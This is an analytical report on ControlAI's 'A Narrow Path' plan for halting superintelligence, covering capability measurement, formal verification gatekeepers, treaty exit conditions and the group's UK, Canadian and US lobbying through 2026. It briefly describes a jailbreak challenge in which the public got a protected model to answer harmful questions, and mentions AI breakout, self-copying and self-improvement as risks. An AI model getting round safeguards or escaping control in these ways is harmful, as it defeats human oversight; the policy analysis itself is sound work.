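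One attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates capability from these results by assuming that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% then counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Other curves fit the data about as well and would give different distances between models.

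Another is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes was larger than all previous AI progress on this measure, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight to get from one minute to 293. Both descriptions are correct, but they give very different impressions of how fast AI is improving.

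This matters for Miotti's plan to find the dangerous level and stop well short of it. Suppose regulators somehow learned that models become dangerous at a horizon of 1,000 hours, and set the limit at 500. The margin would be only one doubling. METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so developers could close that gap in less than four months. A bridge engineer can halve the permitted load because load has a true scale, but AI regulators can only use a ranking safely, for instance by forbidding any model that outperforms one whose risks they already know.

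The essay compares this to early thermometry, but finds AI harder to measure in some respects. People broadly agree about what is hot, but not about which AI is impressive. AI also has few fixed points to measure against, and researchers keep designing new benchmarks around tasks that current models do badly, so the measure changes as the models do.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether different intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. People would rank far below bats, for example, on navigating by sound. If there is no single quantity to measure, regulators would do better to measure particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. That would be enough for much of the plan, though it could miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

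### Does the theory have to come first?

Docker pointed out that engineers usually build something first and understand it later. They ran steam engines for about a century before anyone had a good theory of heat. Miotti agreed that companies can build AI without a theory, as they are doing now, but said they can't make it safe that way. After a factory explodes, engineers can study the wreckage and build a better one, but nobody would be left to try again after a mistake that killed everyone.

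Miotti gave the example of the atomic bomb. Before the first test, physicists had a theory they could use to calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere. He said some later explosions were still orders of magnitude larger than expected. That is an exaggeration, but the most famous case, the Castle Bravo test of 1954, was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, because the designers had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. Having an established theory limited the error but didn't prevent it, so even a mature science of intelligence would need large safety margins.

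A theory would also help people build more powerful AI. The Technium, a blog about technology, describes how steam engineers wasted decades on inefficient machines until they understood that power comes from a difference in temperature. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, wants physics, neuroscience and AI research to produce a science that explains intelligence and improves it. For A Narrow Path, improving intelligence is a danger, because research that governments had funded for safety might lead to a discovery that shortened breakout times. Phase 2 would therefore need the kind of vetting that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for MAGIC, even though a new science normally advances through open publication.

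### Safe by design

Phase 2 also calls for engineers to write down precisely what a system must and must not do, and then prove that it complies, a method called formal verification. Miotti said it already protects some military helicopter and nuclear software, although it is slow and expensive. He would start with proofs about the most important parts of an AI, under stated assumptions such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection.

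He cited the work of David Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that keeps an AI agent within agreed limits for a particular use. For example, an AI managing an electricity grid might be required to keep every power line within its rated current. When the AI proposes a change, the gatekeeper uses a mathematical model of the grid to check whether any line could overload. If the gatekeeper can't prove that the change is safe, it blocks the change. ARIA aimed to demonstrate such a system in at least one narrow field.

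Nobody has to understand the AI for this to work, which is a great advantage. But the proof is only as reliable as the model of the grid. If a storm has damaged a line and the model still treats it as working, a change that passes the check could cause a blackout.

The rules are even harder to write for a general system. Engineers can define an overloaded power line in numbers, but nobody has a mathematical definition of helping somebody make a biological weapon. AI has become much better at proving theorems since the interview, so producing the proofs may soon be easier than deciding exactly what to prove, which people would still have to do.

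### What would end the halt?

Neither the summary of A Narrow Path nor Miotti's interview gives a condition for lifting the restrictions. The target is "at least 20 years", so the ban on superintelligence would not automatically expire after 20 years. Miotti says only that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to control it. Success in Phase 2 wouldn't end the ban either, since transformative AI is supposed to make superintelligence unnecessary.

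Other treaties offer little guidance on when to lift the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies what would count as success and end the treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Finke then rated possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. The criteria included accuracy, meaning that a condition is met only when the risk has fallen, and sovereignty, meaning how much control governments keep over their own decisions.

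| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later by a new organisation | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The end of a fixed term is clear, but it has no connection to whether AI has become safe. A technical test could tie the limits to safety, if somebody can design a good one. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten questions, and nobody got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits based on the first result would have done so too soon.

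A council of experts could weigh many kinds of evidence and notice when a company had merely trained its model to pass a test. But governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept. They would also be wary of letting a few scientists make final decisions about their economies.

Finke's own proposal is a compromise in which the first agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any country could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken.

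This might attract more signatures than a 20-year commitment, but it would be a poor way to secure a 20-year halt. If governments kept failing to agree, and the treaty allowed repeated extensions, reaching 20 years would take eight extensions. Even if each extension had a 90% chance of approval, the halt would have only a 43% chance of lasting 20 years.

The Future of Life Institute has gathered more than 71,000 signatures for a different rule. Governments would ban superintelligence and not lift the ban before there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The statement doesn't define consensus or support, but the ban would continue if people disagreed. This rule fits A Narrow Path much better than Finke's proposal does.

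### Ending too late or too early

A ban that continues by default could become permanent. If a treaty has no provision for ending, international law normally requires all its members to agree to end it, so one government could keep the ban in force to protect its own industry or to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. Researchers might also need to build very powerful AI to show that they can control it, which the ban would prevent.

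Miotti would probably accept a permanent ban on superintelligence more readily than permanent limits on all less capable AI. Those wider limits could do great harm, for instance if they delayed a cancer treatment by ten years. Governments could reduce that harm by reviewing the compute limits separately and leaving the ban in place.

If ControlAI is right about extinction, ending the halt too early would be worse than ending it too late, because nobody could reverse the decision. A fixed date would also encourage companies to prepare for the end of the halt. Japan made similar preparations under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted the size of battleships and their guns. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and while the treaty still applied, its navy began designing the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. Construction started less than a year after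 the treaty lapsed.

AI companies could do the same with chips and training methods, so removing the limits all at once could produce an enormous jump in capability. Finke expects the limits to rise gradually, which would let researchers test each generation of models before the next is allowed.

Better measurement of dangerous abilities would make it easier to decide when to lift the limits. Finke notes that a rule based directly on such abilities, such as copying itself without human help, might never need relaxing, because it would not restrict safe systems. The compute limits need an end mainly because compute is a proxy for danger, so they forbid harmless work along with dangerous work.

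### Should people become more intelligent too?

One commenter on the plan's summary agreed with nearly all of it but wanted another phase for human intelligence augmentation, which means making people more intelligent, perhaps through genetics, drugs or devices connected to the brain. Another commenter published a rival plan, *A Path to Human Autonomy*, which argues that people can keep control of the future but may have to rethink what it means to be human.

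The commenter who proposed the extra phase gave no reasons, but there is a good case for it. If the control problem is too hard for today's scientists, more intelligent ones might solve it. They would also be better able to check a powerful AI's work, and they would start with human values, which nobody knows how to give a machine reliably.

Time is a serious difficulty, because a child born in the first year of the halt, with whatever genetic advantages doctors could offer, would barely have started university by the end. Drugs and brain implants could help adults sooner, but nobody has shown that either can turn an ordinary scientist into a great one. More intelligent people might also find better training methods, which would make the compute limits fail sooner.

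Augmentation would therefore make most sense if the halt lasted much longer than 20 years. The plan's main prohibitions apply to machines, so they would not prevent research into augmentation. But governments already have to agree on what AI companies may build, and adding a programme to change human beings would probably lose the plan more support than it gained.

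## How has ControlAI campaigned for the plan, and have its demands changed?

ControlAI began contacting British politicians within about two months of publishing *A Narrow Path*. In 2025 it turned this work into the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), a campaign that people in any country can copy. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position.

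### Why ControlAI went to lawmakers

ControlAI describes *A Narrow Path* as groundwork for this campaign. The plan set out what governments should do, but few of the people who would have to carry it out had heard of the danger it addressed. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), a summary posted on LessWrong, Miotti argues that countries will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, or stay vigilant for years, unless their leaders are deeply convinced that they must.

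ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* also explains the choice by criticising the alternatives. Organisations such as METR test AI models for dangerous behaviour, but nothing obliges a company to act on the results. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, tried to place people it trusted in AI companies and governments, which ControlAI calls undemocratic. ControlAI accuses many people who feared extinction of playing down the risk in public. Some LessWrong users had criticised an early open letter on AI because they distrusted governments or expected a backlash. ControlAI replies that society cannot deal with a problem that experts keep secret.

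The criticism of METR is only partly right. Tests cannot stop a company, but ControlAI's own licensing system would need them, because a regulator has to know what a model can do before it can refuse permission.

### What the model brief keeps and drops

In its model brief, ControlAI asks a country to turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator. The brief keeps the plan's main prohibitions, its three licences and their compute thresholds. ControlAI presents these measures as a way to fulfil promises governments made at the 2023 and 2024 AI summits, which makes them easier for a minister to accept.

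The brief's rule on breakout is stricter than the one in Miotti's account of the plan. It covers access to outside systems "even with authorisation" if the regulator considers that access unsafe. A regulator could therefore have intervened in a case like Shlegeris's, where the AI agent had only the access its owner gave it.

The brief leaves out the treaty, the International AI Safety Commission, the joint laboratory GUARD and all of Phase 2. ControlAI still wants a treaty, but expects national laws to come first. Each country that acts should make it easier to persuade the next, until enough of them support an international agreement to enforce the rules everywhere.

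This is a sensible start, because a member of parliament can vote for a national law but cannot create an international inspectorate. However, the first countries to adopt the brief would restrict their own companies while other countries raced ahead, the situation Phase 1 was supposed to prevent.

### What have lawmakers signed?

British supporters sign a three-paragraph statement. They note that prominent scientists and company chiefs consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialised AI but warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

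The statement does not mention compute limits, licences or even a ban on superintelligence. Labour had promised binding regulation of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without asking for anything new. That helps explain how ControlAI found supporters in every major party, but it also makes their number poor evidence of support for *A Narrow Path*.

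These are ControlAI's own counts:

| Date | Lawmakers briefed | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| First three months of the British campaign | Not given | More than 20 in the UK |
| January 2026 | More than 200 | More than 110 in the UK |
| March 2026 | 279, plus over 90 US congressional offices | More than 110 in the UK |
| May 2026 | More than 160 meetings in the UK | 125 in the UK |
| August 2026 | More than 400 in four countries | More than 125 in the UK and 30 in Canada |

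The May figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by members of Torchbearer Community. The assessment acknowledges that it is not independent, because Torchbearer Community collaborates with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped to found it. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the parliaments and assemblies of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About half of the 93 were MPs, or roughly 7% of the House of Commons.

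ControlAI persuaded about 48.5% of the politicians it met who had not already supported the campaign. If that rate applies to all 160 meetings, the meetings produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so came by email or from people who had decided before the meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, but these brought in only an estimated five to ten supporters.

The assessment calls the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics. This is fair if one counts all 125 signatories and allows for a full-time staff of only about three. The campaign looks slower if one counts only MPs. ControlAI recruited about 46 in 16 months, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 in a year. But many MPs already wanted that referendum, whereas very few had thought about superintelligence.

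ControlAI had much less contact with ministers, who decide which bills the government will support. The same assessment found that ministers held 530 meetings about AI with industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

Results elsewhere are more recent. In Canada, ControlAI's work led to parliamentary hearings at which Miotti and others testified. Canadian supporters sign a stronger text than British ones. The Canadian text asks the country to negotiate an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence and includes verification, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. In the United States, ControlAI reports over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and more than 195,000 messages from voters, though these figures measure campaign effort more than agreement. ControlAI also had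 one employee in Germany, and its *Superintelligent AI* gives no separate number of German supporters.

The impact report gives no figure for ControlAI's budget, but describes it as small compared to the scale of the problem and puts the team at fewer than 15 people. lgonza nevertheless recommends ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. The comparison with other campaigns uses staff numbers and signatures, not money, so it cannot show how much a donation would reduce that risk.

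### From signatures to bills

The British campaign reached Parliament's agenda in January 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Fairfax led a debate on 8 January about keeping advanced AI controllable, and three weeks later Lord Hunt asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support. The government was noncommittal. In February its spokesman, Lord Leong, told the Lords that there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence and that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Hansard.

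In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of ControlAI's supporters, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The shutdown power is one of the plan's more practical measures, because the government would need it regardless of its views on superintelligence. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

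On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) had reported the day before that ControlAI drafted it. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers. Their letter is much better evidence of support for ControlAI's demands than the general statement, because the signatories backed a specific prohibition, but it does not commit them to a compute limit or a licensing system.

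The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next stage, the second reading, for 13 November, but Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support. Sobel described the bill partly as a way to make the government face the threat.

Other parliamentarians were asking for AI legislation at about the same time. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a broad AI law and a single regulator with enforcement powers. In October the Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to ask for limits on the development of superintelligence and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

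In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison (Global News, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Out-Law mentions ControlAI's work with legislators in other countries but does not credit the group with this bill.

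Out-Law thought the American bill had little chance because Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, and President Trump could veto it.

### Superintelligence and its precursors

In April 2026, Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's American work, and Gabriel Alfour said ControlAI was asking Washington for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with international rules to regulate and monitor its precursors. They opposed both a ban on new American data centres and the deregulation of AI.

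Leahy and Alfour define superintelligence as AI powerful enough to outsmart, outdo and outcompete humanity. Precursors are everything critical to building it, such as chips, training methods and today's most capable models. They want a country to ban superintelligence even if no other does, but to restrict precursors only through their proposed conditional agreements.

A ban on new American data centres would restrict a precursor in only one country. American companies could spend the money on better training methods, use the data centres they already have, or build new ones abroad. Chinese companies could carry on as before. Leahy and Alfour call the ban unilateral disarmament because the United States would give up an advantage and hope that its rivals followed.

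This is mostly convincing, though it understates the effect of such a ban. A company cannot quickly replace a cancelled data centre with a better algorithm, and moving abroad takes time and requires a willing host country. The ban would probably delay American companies somewhat. But a delay in only one country is little comfort to anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone.

The same objections apply to parts of *A Narrow Path*. Under Phase 0, countries would adopt compute limits immediately, and a limit on the speed of data centres would hold back American companies much as a building ban would. The Sanders bill would also pause advanced AI until sufficient safety mechanisms exist, according to *Congress*, a Food & Water Watch petition supporting the bill. ControlAI's reasoning would count against that pause if it applied only in the United States.

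### What changed between 2024 and 2026?

The draft British bill shows how ControlAI would now write its demands into law. The table compares the bill and the April article with the earlier proposals.

| Subject | *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Model brief, 2025 | Article and British bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Nobody builds it for at least 20 years | Prohibited | Prohibited worldwide, with penalties up to life in prison in Britain |
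| AI that improves AI | Forbidden for found systems | Forbidden | An offence in Britain if the AI works with "material autonomy" |
| Large training runs | Need a licence | Need a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP | Cloud providers record who uses their chips |
| Large data centres | Need a licence and have a speed limit | Need a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Monitored at home, restricted by international agreement |
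| International institutions | A treaty, IASC and GUARD | None | An agreement with mutual verification |
| Transformative AI | The goal of Phase 2 | Not included | Not included |

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition avoids the problem of measuring general intelligence. It also means the ban could cover a system that is exceptionally good at hacking but poor at most other tasks.

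The bill treats computing power as a "precursor resource". The largest suppliers would have to record each customer's identity, how much computing power the customer receives and, as far as they know, what it is for. They would also have to report their total capacity to the government, and any supplier that suspected an offence would have to report it. The clauses on compute set no FLOP threshold and do not require a licence to train a model.

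Compute limits have therefore moved from the centre of the programme towards its enforcement. In the bill, computing power helps the government find forbidden projects. In the April article, the size of a country's data centres can trigger export controls against it. Neither text gives a numerical threshold, but ControlAI has not said it has abandoned the limits.

The new approach works better as algorithms improve, because a ban on a dangerous ability applies however little computation a developer needs. Its disadvantage is the loss of breakout time. The British government would know that a company was using 100,000 chips but could not refuse permission in advance. It would have to show that the company was committing an offence, and by then the company might have finished training.

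To make that easier to show, the bill lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies. Developers would have to remove training data that builds these skills and avoid rewarding them. Deliberately improving one would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A firm that trained a model to autonomously break into networks to help banks fix weaknesses could therefore commit an offence punishable by life imprisonment.

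The rule on automated research has changed in two ways. In 2024 Miotti would have allowed Nvidia to use AI to design chips, but the bill's ban includes the design of AI hardware, which closes one route to self-improvement. However, the ban applies only when the AI has a real influence on the research and no person has approved the work before each important stage. Miotti's original rule would clearly have forbidden a company from letting its model do nearly everything while an employee approves each next step, but the bill could allow it.

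The bill also shows that ControlAI does not apply its new distinction consistently. Automated research is a precursor, yet Britain would ban it unilaterally. This could matter because Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has its headquarters in London.

### Criticism of the campaign

The British government's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in autumn 2026 that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacks the necessary energy and data centres and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model, so he would not pass a bill "for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thinks this overstates the law. A developer who trains on copied material without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners but usually not prosecution, and a company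 that paid for its data could train a model legally. A shortage of data centres also does not prohibit anyone from developing one.

Breese also describes a conflict between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already does, such as false military intelligence and damage to mental health. ControlAI concentrates on superintelligence because it considers extinction the worst risk. Its statement explicitly supports specialised AI, which answers the complaint that it opposes useful technology. It does not resolve the conflict Breese describes, because Parliament has limited time and a bill on superintelligence would do little for people whom AI harms today.

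In *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), the futurist David Wood considers the more basic objection that any plan to prevent superintelligence needs countries to cooperate to a degree that seems impossible, and for an implausibly long time. Like Miotti, he replies that nobody wins a "suicide race", and adds that less powerful AI can deliver most of the benefits. He supports ControlAI's statement but insists that an agreement must include both the United States and China. The campaign has no reported supporters in the Chinese government, and in Washington it has mostly obtained meetings.

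### What have governments adopted?

By December 2026, no government had adopted the plan's ban on superintelligence or created IASC or GUARD. Breese reported in October that no country had a law specifically about superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act uses the same training threshold as ControlAI, but it became law before *A Narrow Path* appeared and requires no licence. American officials have restricted access to some models but have not stopped anyone from training them.

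Burnham came closer to ControlAI's language on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He proposed four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. Britain will seek agreement on them as a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

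ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, but Burnham attributed his warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The institute told him in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (Self 2026, *Burnham*). It added that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. The letter supports ControlAI's case for acting early. It also suggests that ControlAI is too dismissive of organisations that test models, such as the institute, since it helped lead the Prime Minister to say much of what ControlAI had been telling politicians for two years.

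The guardrails would let independent experts check whether a company is managing its risks, but do not include a power to stop it. The announcement contains no ban, compute limit or licence. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and a binding rule on automated AI research would be the obvious thing for ControlAI to press for.
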